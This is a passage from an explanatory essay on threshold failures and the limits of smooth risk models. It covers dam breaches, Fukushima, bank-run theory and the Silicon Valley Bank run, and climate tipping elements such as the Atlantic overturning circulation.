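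A natural dam in Taiwan is an example of this delay. In July 2025, the largest landslide ever recorded there blocked the Matai'an River with a barrier about 200 m high (Petley, 2026, *The 23 Sept 2025 landslide dam breach on the Matai'an River*). The lake behind it grew to about 91 million cubic metres. The authorities installed gauges and cameras, although steep ground and the lack of roads made this difficult (Lai, Lee and Tsang, 2026, *Investigation of catastrophic deep-seated landslides and landslide dams in Taiwan*). When a typhoon approached in September, the danger was clear enough that officials ordered evacuations (Eos, 2025).

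Water began flowing over the landslide dam in Hualien, Taiwan, at around noon on 23 September. In He and Zhang's simulations (*Earthquake-typhoon-induced landslide dam disaster chain in Hualien, Taiwan*, 2026), the flow reached 6,612 cubic metres per second by 15:38 and a peak of 9,309 by 16:24. *Catastrophic Landslide Dam Formation and Failure in Eastern Taiwan*, a 2026 presentation, attributes the failure to surface erosion and reports that the lake fell 33 m in one hour.

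Nineteen people died and five went missing. Without the evacuation, as many as 136 might have died, according to an estimate by He and Zhang. The threshold was easy to predict, but the size of the flood was not, because estimates of peak flow for such dams are commonly wrong by a factor of ten. Few people had directly observed the first stage of the breach, so in April 2026 a Taiwanese team built and breached a 1:50 scale model, International Water Power reported.

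A dam can overflow without breaching immediately. By the end of July 2026, water had flowed over another landslide dam a few kilometres to the north, and Eos (2026) reported that the lake behind it still held about 6.2 million cubic metres.

### Earth dams and concrete dams

Concrete resists flowing water far better than soil does, so a concrete dam can often survive an overflow that would destroy an earth dam. In 1963 a mountainside slid into the lake behind the Vajont dam in Italy and threw a huge wave over the top. The dam is still standing, but the wave killed about 2,000 people in the valley.

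Concrete dams also have failure thresholds. The force of water on an upright wall grows with the square of the water's depth, and its tendency to tip the wall over grows with the cube. Water 10% deeper therefore pushes 21% harder and has a 33% greater tipping effect. Both effects increase smoothly, but the dam holds only until it slides, cracks or its foundation gives way. In 1959 the rock under one side of the Malpasset dam in France gave way as the lake filled for the first time. The thin concrete arch burst almost at once, and more than 400 people died. An overflowing earth dam usually leaves people more time to escape.

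### Banqiao and Derna

In August 1975 a typhoon dropped more than a metre of rain in three days on parts of Henan province in China. At the Banqiao dam, an earth embankment, the water rose to about 0.3 m above the wall that protected the crest from waves. The formula above gives a flow of only about 0.28 cubic metres per second over each metre of wall at that depth. After the dam broke, about 700 million cubic metres escaped in six hours, an average of more than 30,000 cubic metres per second.

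Sixty-two dams failed in the region. Estimates of the death toll range from about 26,000 to 240,000. The higher figures include people who died later of hunger and disease.

The failure of one dam can cause the next dam downstream to fail, much as the failure of one bridge hanger can cause others to fail. *Investigating the failure mechanisms of cascade landslide dams under overtopping conditions* reports laboratory experiments in which peak flow increased from each dam to the next one downstream, and the lower dams eroded faster.

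The Libyan city of Derna lay below two embankment dams when Storm Daniel struck in September 2023. The upper dam could hold about 22.5 million cubic metres of water and the lower one, about a kilometre from the city, only 1.5 million. When the upper dam failed, the lower one could not contain the flood, and water swept whole neighbourhoods into the sea on the night of 10 September. Estimates of the death toll range from about 5,900 to 20,000. A Libyan hydrologist had warned in 2022 that the dams needed urgent maintenance.

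### Oroville and Edenville

Oroville Dam in California, an earth dam and the tallest dam in the United States, came close to disaster in February 2017 without any water going over its main embankment. The concrete channel that normally carried away excess water broke up, so operators reduced the flow through it, and the lake rose. On 11 February the lake spilled over a concrete emergency weir for the first time and ran down the bare hillside below.

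At its peak, the overflow was only about half a metre deep and carried about 360 cubic metres per second, less than 4% of what the designers had allowed for. Even so, it eroded the hillside back towards the weir. If the weir had toppled, it would have released a wall of water. Officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave on 12 February, and the operators sent more water down the broken channel. The lake dropped below the weir that evening and the erosion stopped. The operators could still reverse the change because the erosion had not yet reached the weir.

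On 19 May 2020, heavy rain had raised the lake behind the Edenville Dam in Michigan to a record level. The water was still below the crest when a section of the embankment slumped and flowed away within seconds. An independent forensic team concluded in 2022 that sand in the embankment had liquefied without an earthquake, a process called static liquefaction. In loose, wet sand, a small increase in load can make the grains shift closer together. The trapped water then carries the load that the grains had carried, and the sand flows like a liquid.

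The flood then overtopped and destroyed the Sanford Dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, and the damage came to more than $200 million, according to International Water Power's *Michigan's dam safety lessons* (2026).

The Edenville Dam collapse shows how an agent could monitor the wrong safety feature. An agent that measured the height of the crest above the water, as in the reservoir example, would have recorded a positive number until the collapse. The rising water mattered, but the relevant limit was the strength of the sand inside the embankment, which nobody was measuring.

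### Failures in 2025 and 2026

On 6 July 2026, typhoon rains broke the dam of the Liulan Reservoir in southern China. Two sections gave way at about 11 a.m., leaving a 50-metre gap (Zhang, *China dam collapse*, 2026). Xinhua reported 26 confirmed deaths (*State Council establishes special team to investigate deadly south China reservoir breach*, 2026). The advocacy group Probe International attributes the breach to saturated soil and more floodwater than the earth dam could discharge (*Typhoon Maysak exposes decades of neglect after 66-year-old dam collapses*, 2026). Official investigators had not settled the cause by late July, when they asked the public for evidence (Liu, *China turns to public for help in deadly dam collapse probe*, 2026).

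In July 2025, a flood near Beijing killed 32 people at a care home on low ground. Investigators found that high water from a river and its tributaries arrived together, overflowed the embankments and breached them, according to Xinhua's *Report on fatal flood disaster at Beijing elderly care center released* (2026). They also criticised flood monitoring and the patrols that should have checked the embankments.

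Sometimes the barrier that fails has never been mapped. On 26 August 2026, a flood swept down the Bhote Koshi River from the border between Nepal and China. *Bhotekoshi–Trishuli Catastrophic Flood Report* (Chand, Kayastha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a mass of ice and rock probably fell into a tributary and may have blocked it briefly before the water broke through. By the end of August, the authorities had confirmed about 734 deaths, and about 2,500 people were still out of contact. These findings are preliminary, but if they are right, the dam formed and failed too quickly for anyone to measure its height.

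### The flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami roughly 14 m high arrived, but the operator had prepared for one of about 6 m. The water was high enough to flow over the sea wall without eroding it, and it flooded the ground on which Units 1 to 4 stood, 10 m above sea level.

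A wave of 9 m would probably have stayed below that ground, wrecking the seawater pumps on the shore, a serious loss, but leaving most of the electrical equipment dry. The actual wave reached generators, switchboards and batteries in the lower levels of several buildings. Two air-cooled generators survived but were useless because the switchboards that distributed their power were under water.

Backup systems give strong protection only if they fail for separate reasons. If each of two generators has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if both depend on equipment in the same basement, a flood there can raise the chance of losing both to nearly 100%. The IAEA's main lessons from the accident include larger margins and independence between a plant's layers of defence.

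A feedback followed here too. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and without power the workers could not cool it reliably, so the water around it boiled away. At about 1,200 °C, the fuel's metal casing reacts rapidly with steam, releasing heat that speeds up the reaction. The reaction also produces hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

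Units 5 and 6 stood on ground 3 m higher. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running, with its switchboard intact. Workers ran cables from it to Unit 5 and brought both reactors to a safe shutdown.

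## Bank runs

Unlike a dam, a bank can fail because people expect it to. Banks promise to return deposits on demand but lend most of the money out for years. If a bank suddenly needs cash, it cannot make a family repay a 20-year mortgage early. It has to sell the loan, and buyers pay less when they know the seller is in a hurry. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once and force the bank to sell loans at these lower prices.

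### The 27th withdrawal

Suppose a bank owes 1 to each of 100 depositors. Its assets will bring in 110 if the bank keeps them, but only 80 if it sells them at once. The bank is solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than its debts, in this case by 10.

To pay out 1 today, the bank has to sell assets that would have brought in 110/80 = 1.375. Each early withdrawal therefore reduces the bank's debts by 1 but its future assets by 1.375. After n withdrawals, the surplus is

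(110 − 1.375n) − (100 − n) = 10 − 0.375n,

which reaches zero between the 26th withdrawal and the 27th.

| Early withdrawals | Remaining assets, if kept | Remaining debts | Surplus | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 26 | 74.25 | 74 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 27 | 72.875 | 73 | −0.125 | 0.998 |
| 40 | 55 | 60 | −5 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 27.5 | 40 | −12.5 | 0.69 |
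| 80 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The bank survives 26 early withdrawals and fails at 27, although the surplus in the table falls linearly, with no jump at that point. After 27 withdrawals, the other 73 depositors would each lose less than 0.2% if none of them withdrew early.

A depositor who expects 27 or more withdrawals has little reason to wait, because waiting would lose them money and leaving early would not. Each withdrawal also makes waiting worse for the remaining depositors. This positive feedback can raise the number of withdrawals from 27 to 80, when the bank runs out of money and the last 20 depositors get nothing.

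The limit of 26 depends on the price the assets fetch in a quick sale. If they sold for 90, the bank could survive 45 withdrawals, and if they sold for 100, it could pay everyone. A bank with several weeks to find buyers will usually get a better price, so the speed of withdrawals matters as well as their number. *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard, 2024) argues that online banking and instant payments have removed delays that used to give banks this time.

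The bank's managers could work out the limit of 26 from their accounts and a good estimate of the sale price, but they cannot determine from the accounts how many depositors will come.

### Two outcomes from one balance sheet

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built the standard model of bank runs. Each unit of money their bank invests is certain to grow to a larger amount, R, after two periods, but returns only 1 if the bank ends the investment after one. Some depositors will need their money after one period, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank insures depositors against this risk by paying more than 1 to anyone who withdraws early, at the expense of those who stay. It pays depositors in the order they arrive until it runs out of money.

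*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. One hundred depositors put in 1 each, R is 2, and 25 of them will need their money early. The bank pays 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank uses up 32 of its 100. The remaining 68 doubles to 136, which gives the other 75 depositors 1.81 each. That is more than they would get by withdrawing early, so they are right to wait.

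Now suppose all 100 try to withdraw early. The bank can pay only 78 of them, because 79 payments of 1.28 come to 101.12. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so those same 75 depositors are right to run.

Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no depositor could do better by acting differently while the others keep doing the same. The assets, the debts and the depositors' needs are identical in both outcomes, so economists say that the model has multiple equilibria.

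If a fraction f of depositors withdraw early, each one who waits receives

2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f),

which falls below 1.28 when f exceeds 0.5625. The tipping point is therefore a forecast that more than 56.25% of depositors will withdraw. A depositor who expects 27% instead of 25% still waits, so small doubts do no harm. Diamond concludes that a run needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees and believes that others have seen. A newspaper story can be enough even if many readers know that it is false, because they may expect other people to act on it. Diamond and Dybvig suggest a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots.

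Bank runs are a counterexample in which the threshold lies in depositors' beliefs. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the same bank can survive or fail depending on whether depositors expect others to withdraw, so the outcome is not a function of the bank's condition. Measured on the bank's own state, the distance between the two cases is zero, so a smooth risk model must assign both the same risk, however large the Lipschitz constant L is. At the crest of the reservoir, by contrast, risk jumps but is still a function of the water level.

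If a designer includes the depositors' forecast of withdrawals as an input, Diamond's bank has an ordinary threshold at 56.25%. But nobody can measure that forecast directly. Depositors may disagree, and each one's forecast is partly a guess about the others' forecasts.

Diamond and Dybvig chose riskless assets in order to isolate panic from every other cause. Their result therefore proves that a run can happen without bad news about the bank, but not that real runs usually do. They contrast their account with an older one by the economist Irving Fisher, who wrote in 1911 that depositors run when a bank's assets no longer cover its debts. Their model also gives no probability for a run, although they show that people will still deposit if they think the probability is small enough. (Deposit insurance and a limit on withdrawals can both eliminate the bad equilibrium in the model.)

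### A cut-off in the fundamentals

Economists have tried to supply the missing probability with global games, models in which each person has a slightly different private estimate of the fundamentals. Fundamentals are the underlying facts that determine how well everyone does, which for a bank means mainly the quality of its investments. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, argue that multiple equilibria arise largely because modellers assume that everyone knows the fundamentals exactly and knows what everyone else will do. If people have only noisy estimates, there can be a single equilibrium.

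Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, applied this idea to Diamond and Dybvig's bank. In their version the investment pays R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and p is higher when the fundamentals are better. They assume that patient depositors, who do not need their money early, will withdraw if the fundamentals are bad enough and keep their money in if the fundamentals are good enough, whatever the other depositors do.

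Suppose a patient depositor's estimate is just above the level below which she would leave regardless of what others do. She knows that some other people probably have slightly lower estimates and will leave, so she expects a partial run and leaves too. Someone with a slightly higher estimate can work this out and so has reason to leave too, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from the level at which everyone stays. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, below which patient depositors withdraw and above which they wait.

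The proof was harder than for most global games because the incentive to join a bank run does not keep rising as more people join. Once the bank is sure to run out of money, each extra person in the queue lowers everyone's chance of being paid, which weakens the incentive to join.

The cut-off can be calculated from Diamond's numbers. Suppose the investment pays 2 with probability p, and depositors have almost exact information and care only about their average payment. A depositor exactly at the cut-off considers every level of withdrawals from 25% to 100% equally likely. If the bank pays 1.10 for leaving early, she gets an average of 1.09 by leaving, because the money may run out before her turn. If she waits, she gets an average of 1.37 if the investment succeeds and nothing if it fails. Leaving and waiting pay the same on average when p is 80%, so that is the cut-off.

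| Payment for leaving early | Patient depositors leave even if they expect each other to stay | Patient depositors leave in the global game |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | p below 50% | p below 50% |
| 1.05 | p below 53% | p below 66% |
| 1.10 | p below 57% | p below 80% |
| 1.15 | p below 61% | p below 95% |

A panic occurs when p is between the values in the last two columns. For example, at a payment of 1.10 and a p of 70%, patient depositors would receive 1.35 on average if they all waited, yet they run. A bank that offers a higher payment is also more prone to runs, and Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should offer less insurance than Diamond and Dybvig recommend.

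The bank's condition now determines whether a run occurs, so a run has a probability. If p falls below 80% in one year out of fifty, the bank that pays 1.10 faces a 2% risk of a run each year.

The global game restores a finite Lipschitz constant. As the fundamentals improve, the share of depositors who withdraw falls in a straight line from 100% to 25%, across a band twice as wide as the largest error in their estimates. If p measures the fundamentals and estimates can be wrong by up to one percentage point, the constant is 0.75/0.02 = 37.5 per unit of p. If the largest error is a tenth of a point, it is 375. Better private information therefore makes the decline steeper, and the decline approaches a jump as the errors shrink to zero.

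How far this rescues the smooth model depends on the assumptions about information. Goldstein and Pauzner acknowledge that multiple equilibria return if there is no level of fundamentals at which everyone keeps their money in the bank, although they give reasons to prefer the same cut-off even then. Their result also requires the errors to follow a particular distribution, though a wider range of distributions works if depositors' strategies are simple enough. Depositors also share some of their information, and if they all see the same accurate public number, such as a share price, two equilibria can return.

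These assumptions are hard to check for a real bank. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) use a language model to simulate depositors and argue that the probability of a run is only as credible as the modeller's assumptions about information. The modeller has to specify what depositors see, how noisy it is and what they all know that the others know. During a run, people also learn from the withdrawals and messages it produces. Small mistakes in the assumptions can matter because those details determine which equilibrium occurs.

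### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its clients deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of that money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These were very likely to pay in full, but fixed-rate bonds lose market value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more.

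Silicon Valley Bank's losses on its bonds grew smoothly as interest rates rose. Figures in the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) imply that SVB had about $91 billion in bonds it meant to hold to maturity. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their market value by roughly 6%, or $5.6 billion. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that by the end of 2022 the losses exceeded $15 billion, more than the bank's $11.8 billion in tangible common equity, the shareholder capital available to absorb losses. At market prices, SVB was arguably insolvent months before it failed.

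SVB's capital ratio, the usual measure of a bank's safety, did not reflect its losses on these bonds. Accounting rules allowed SVB to record the bonds at the price it had paid, so the losses appeared in its financial statements but did not reduce its regulatory capital. Its main capital ratio was 12%, compared with an average of 10% at large American banks. On 1 March 2023, only one of the 24 analysts who covered its shares recommended selling them.

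On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The same day, another California bank, Silvergate, announced that it would close. SVB's depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March. The bank told supervisors to expect withdrawals of more than $100 billion on 10 March, and the state regulator closed it that morning. The two days' withdrawals would have totaled roughly four-fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022.

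SVB is therefore a poor example of a healthy bank that panic destroyed. The bond losses gave depositors a good reason to worry, and about 94% of deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at large banks. The Federal Reserve puts much of the blame on managers, who removed protection against rising interest rates and had no workable plan for obtaining cash in a crisis. When the bank failed its own stress tests for withdrawals, they changed the tests' assumptions. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review* (2023) adds that managers poorly explained the plan to raise money. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve said it had hired an outside party for another review of the failure, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

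The bond losses had built up over a year and were much the same on 7 March as on 9 March, so they do not explain the timing of the run. They had used up the bank's safety margin, as corrosion did at Champlain Towers South. The announcement of the plan, which was meant to strengthen the balance sheet, then started the run by changing what depositors expected one another to do.

### Twenty-two runs

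If a bank's condition determined whether it suffered a run, similar banks should have had similar experiences in March 2023. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, 2024) tested this with confidential records of payments between more than 600 American banks. They counted a bank as having a run if its net outflow on any day between 9 and 14 March was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. Twenty-two banks met this test, but only SVB and Signature Bank failed in those days.

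A few large depositors drove the runs. On the worst days, the value of payments leaving these banks roughly tripled, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. Some banks lost 10% of their assets in a day. Nineteen banks had runs on Monday 13 March, even though the authorities had guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature the evening before. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog, describes how the runs stopped on Tuesday as abruptly as they had begun.

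The banks that suffered runs were weaker on average, with less cash and capital and a larger share of uninsured deposits. But Cipriani and colleagues found that nine of these 22 banks were not in the worst tenth for cash, capital, uninsured deposits or bond losses, while 37 of the 602 banks without runs were in the worst tenth for at least two. The weak banks that avoided runs did not have even slightly raised outflows. A statistical model based on the banks' characteristics gave those with runs an average probability of 10.9%, which was higher than the 3.3% for the rest but still far too low to predict a run.

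Bond losses were not a statistically significant predictor of runs in this comparison. They averaged about 10% of capital at banks with runs and 5% at the others, but with only 22 runs, that difference could be due to chance. The result is weak evidence against bond losses as a cause, especially at SVB, where they exceeded shareholders' equity.

Cipriani and colleagues call the unexplained variation "largely a sun spot outcome", meaning that it came from a shift in expectations unrelated to the banks' condition. That may be too strong, because their records do not identify the customers who made the payments, and some of that variation could be due to who the depositors were and whom they knew. The abstract of their June 2026 revision lists coordination through public signals alongside solvency, liquidity and the concentration of deposits.

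The best evidence that beliefs matter is that 18 of the 22 banks had publicly traded shares. About 7.6% of publicly traded banks suffered runs, compared with 1.0% of private ones, and other differences between the banks explained little of this gap. Every depositor can see a falling share price and knows that the others can see it too. But the falling price could also reflect real news about the bank, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of beliefs.

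Social media can make information public in the same way. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that banks with high exposure to Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the SVB run. Share prices are an imperfect guide to withdrawals. Of 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20%, only nine suffered a run in the payments data. But Cookson and colleagues also found that exposure to Twitter, combined with the usual weaknesses, predicted larger outflows of deposits that quarter.

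Attention, rather than negative tweets, amplified the risk of a run, particularly when people shared tweets widely. This fits Diamond's example of the false newspaper story, in which readers react to how many other people have read it.

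## Climate tipping elements

Parts of the climate, like banks, have feedbacks strong enough to move them from one state to another. A bank run can be over in days, but the change takes about ten years for coral reefs and thousands of years for an ice sheet. Scientists call such a part of the climate a tipping element if it is at least roughly 1,000 km across and human activity could push it past a tipping point this century.

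*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for each candidate tipping element. To count as a tipping element, a part of the climate system must undergo change that becomes self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming. This happens when an initial change causes, through one pass of a feedback loop, a further change at least as large as itself. A nuclear chain reaction meets the same condition when k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, reaches 1.

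Most climate feedbacks are too weak to sustain a change without further warming. When Arctic sea ice melts in summer, for example, the dark water underneath absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. But other processes carry the extra heat away, and so far the ice has shrunk roughly in proportion to total emissions. If the warming stopped, the summer loss would probably stop too.

### The simplest model

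One short equation reproduces the main features of a tipping element:

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current on some scale, and r is the external forcing, such as warming. The term x is a positive feedback that drives the system away from zero, and −x³ is a negative feedback that dominates when x is large.

The system is in equilibrium wherever the right-hand side is zero, which for r = 0 means at −1, 0 and 1. The equilibria at −1 and 1 are stable because small disturbances near them die away. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable and separates the other two, so a system that starts below 0 settles at −1 and one that starts above 0 settles at 1.

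As r rises, the lower stable state and the boundary move towards each other. They meet at x = −0.577, when r is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, and then both vanish, leaving only the upper state. Such a change in the set of resting states is called a bifurcation. Similarly, the upper state vanishes when r falls below −0.385. The table shows a system as r rises very slowly from −0.39 to 0.39 and then falls again.

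| r | x while r rises | x while r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Raising r from 0.38 to 0.39 moves the resting state x by about 1.8. Lowering r back to 0.38, or even to 0, does not reverse this. The system returns only when r drops below −0.385, a behavior called hysteresis. At r = 0, x can therefore be either −1 or 1, and the value of r alone does not determine which.

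### Three routes to tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three routes to tipping, one of which is crossing a bifurcation. Another is noise, which can tip a system while both stable states still exist. For an ocean current, the noise is mostly weather. In the cubic model, a disturbance has to move x by 1 to cross the boundary between the two states when r is 0, but by only 0.11 when r is 0.38. A noisy system is therefore likely to tip somewhat before r reaches the bifurcation.

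The remaining route is to change conditions faster than the system can follow. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate it with the equation

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where λ is the outside condition and μ is a fixed positive number. The stable state is at −λ − √μ and the boundary is at −λ + √μ. As λ rises, both slide downwards together and stay exactly 2√μ apart, so no value of λ causes a bifurcation.

The system needs time to keep up with its moving stable state. If λ rises at a steady speed v, the system eventually lags by √μ − √(μ − v). With μ = 1, the lag is 0.29 at a speed of 0.5 and 0.9 at a speed of 0.99. Above a speed of 1, the formula has no real solution, and the system falls further behind until it crosses the boundary and runs away. This runaway depends on how fast λ rises, so no single value of λ marks the threshold.

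The cubic model cannot tip in this way while r stays between −0.385 and 0.385. Its lower stable state is always below −0.577 and its boundary is always above that value, so a system that starts in the lower state stays below the boundary however fast r changes. Whether the speed of change matters therefore depends on how the stable states move, which scientists have to work out separately for each tipping element.

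### Estimates of the thresholds

Armstrong McKay and colleagues combined models, observations and evidence from past climates to estimate the level of global warming at which each element would tip. The temperatures in the table are relative to pre-industrial times.

| Tipping element | Best estimate (°C) | Range (°C) | Time the change would take (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 | 0.8–3 | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
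| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 | 1–3 | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Low-lying basins of East Antarctica | 3 | 2–6 | 2,000 (500–10,000) |
| Rest of the East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5 | 5–10 | More than 10,000 |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 | 1–2 | 10 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 | 1.4–8 | 50 (15–300) |

As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, creating a feedback. In three models, the threshold is about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7 °C of warming. A fourth showed no threshold for total collapse, though some of the ice loss became irreversible. The ice sheet also shows hysteresis, meaning that it can persist well above the temperature at which it would form. Evidence from models and past climates suggests that it would grow back to its full size only if warming fell below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

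Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and in places the rock slopes downwards inland. The ice begins to float at a line near the coast. If that line retreats down the slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and makes the line retreat further.

Coral reefs tip for a different reason. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that live inside them, and many then die. This happens reef by reef, but heat spreads so evenly across the tropics that many reefs cross their limits at about the same time.

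Estimates have also changed most clearly for reefs. The 2025 edition of Global Tipping Points concludes that, with warming at 1.4 °C, reefs are already crossing their threshold. It lowers the central estimate of that threshold to 1.2 °C, and The Guardian's *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached* gives the range as 1 to 1.5 °C. A mass bleaching that began in 2023 affected more than 80% of the world's reefs. A summary by the Planetary Security Initiative, *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025), puts the probability of losing working reefs at more than 99% even if warming is held at 1.5 °C. The University of Exeter, which led the report, expects that small refuges may survive.

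The 2025 edition adds that parts of the polar ice sheets may also have crossed their thresholds. Today's warming is within the estimated threshold ranges for both the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, so nobody knows whether either has crossed its threshold.

### The Atlantic circulation and its salt

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Instruments across the ocean at 26.5° north measure an average flow of about 17 sverdrups (Sv), or 17 million cubic metres per second. The water sinks in the far north because it has become cold and salty, and therefore dense, as Keating explains in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*

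The Atlantic overturning circulation brings much of the northern Atlantic's salt from the tropics, and this creates a positive feedback. If extra rain or meltwater dilutes the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the circulation slows. A slower circulation brings less salt, so the north becomes fresher still. In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a simple model that such a circulation can have two stable states.

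A stripped-down version of his model needs only two quantities. Let q be the strength of the flow, measured so that temperature differences alone would produce a flow of 1, and let s be the amount by which fresh water in the north reduces it, so that q = 1 − s. Fresh water arrives at a rate F, and the flow flushes it away at a rate q × s. The two balance when

F = q × (1 − q).

The right-hand side peaks at 0.25, when q is 0.5. With F at 0.16 the flow settles at 0.8, and with F at 0.24 it settles at 0.6. If F exceeds 0.25, no strong flow can flush the fresh water away fast enough. The circulation loses the first half of its strength gradually and then collapses, ending as a weak flow of about 0.2 in the opposite direction. If F then returns to 0.16, the flow stays reversed, at about 0.14. In this version, the strong flow comes back only when F has fallen to zero.

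More detailed models often behave similarly when scientists add fresh water to the simulated North Atlantic. Dijkstra (2026), in *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, concludes that today's real circulation also has more than one stable state. Warming has a more complicated effect because it heats the surface water as well as diluting it, and changes how much evaporates.

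### The same temperature at different speeds

A threshold of 4 °C for the AMOC assumes that the circulation would begin to collapse at about that temperature, however the world got there. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, *Nature Climate Change*, August 2026) challenges that assumption.

The researchers used the Community Earth System Model, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice. Like many climate models, it makes the AMOC unrealistically stable. To correct this, they added 0.45 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic and compensated for it elsewhere. With the pre-industrial atmosphere, the circulation in this model collapses at about 0.5 Sv, so their runs started with about 90% of the fresh water needed for collapse. They then raised carbon dioxide linearly to about four times its pre-industrial level,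 at three different rates. Carbon dioxide is currently rising by about 2.6 parts per million (ppm) a year.

| Rise in carbon dioxide per year | Length of the run | Warming when the collapse began |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | No collapse, even at 5.5 °C |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | 2.02 °C |
| 5 ppm | 175 years | 1.99 °C |

They date the start of a collapse to when heat and fresh water at the surface of the northern Atlantic begin, on average, to make the water lighter instead of denser. The flow then took roughly another century to fall below 5 Sv.

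Surface water sinks only if it is as dense as the deep layer it feeds. In the fast runs, the surface grew lighter much more quickly than the interior, which stopped the sinking and started the salt feedback. In the slow run, both grew lighter together, and the warmer ocean had time to lose more water by evaporation, which left it saltier. Sea ice also retreated north, so less of it melted where the water sinks. Around year 800, newly exposed water in the Labrador Sea began to sink too, and the circulation then strengthened by about 3 Sv.

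A much simpler model with five boxes of water shows that the speed of warming alone can decide whether the circulation collapses. As the air over the northern Atlantic warms by 5 °C, the amount of fresh water the circulation can withstand falls from 0.486 to 0.342 Sv. If the supply of fresh water stays at 0.45 Sv, the circulation collapses at any speed of warming. If each degree of warming in the northern water instead cuts the supply by 0.04 Sv, the outcome depends on the speed. When the air warms by 0.01 °C a year, the water eventually warms by 3.17 °C and the supply falls to 0.45 − 0.04 × 3.17 = 0.32 Sv, just below the 0.342 Sv limit. When the air warms by 0.05 °C a year, the circulation collapses, because the limit falls as the air warms but the supply falls only as the water warms, which takes longer.

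The AMOC is therefore a counterexample because its risk depends on the history and speed of warming as well as on the present state. At 2 °C of warming, the circulation was stable in the slow run but had started to collapse in the fast runs. If distance is measured only by temperature, no Lipschitz constant L can fit both results, just as none can fit the two outcomes of Diamond and Dybvig's bank.

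The model is easier to repair here than in the bank example, because scientists can measure the speed of warming. A designer could also include the ocean's heat and salt at every depth, so that the past would matter only through its effects on the water's current state. Even that would not be enough to predict whether the circulation will collapse, because the outcome also depends on how fast carbon dioxide rises from now on.

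The result is tentative because it comes from one detailed model and depends on how much fresh water is added. In a medium-emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv of added fresh water but recovered with 0.18 Sv. Van Westen and colleagues describe a collapse rather than a tipping point because they cannot rule out that the circulation would recover after many centuries.

The two fast runs also weaken the case against temperature thresholds a little. One was twice as fast as the other, yet the collapses began within 0.03 °C of each other, so a threshold of 2 °C would have worked for both. Van Westen and colleagues accept that such thresholds can be useful over years to decades. Their objection is strongest for the longer term, when warming may slow.

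They propose limiting the rate of warming instead, and mention 0.29 °C per decade, which is within the range of projected rates. That figure depends on the assumption that the collapse begins at 2.5 °C in 2060, and comes from dividing the remaining 1 °C of warming by three and a half decades. Jenny Mecking, an oceanographer who was not involved in the study, told Live Science in *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* that the study alone cannot establish how fast is too fast.

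### What 61 experts could agree on

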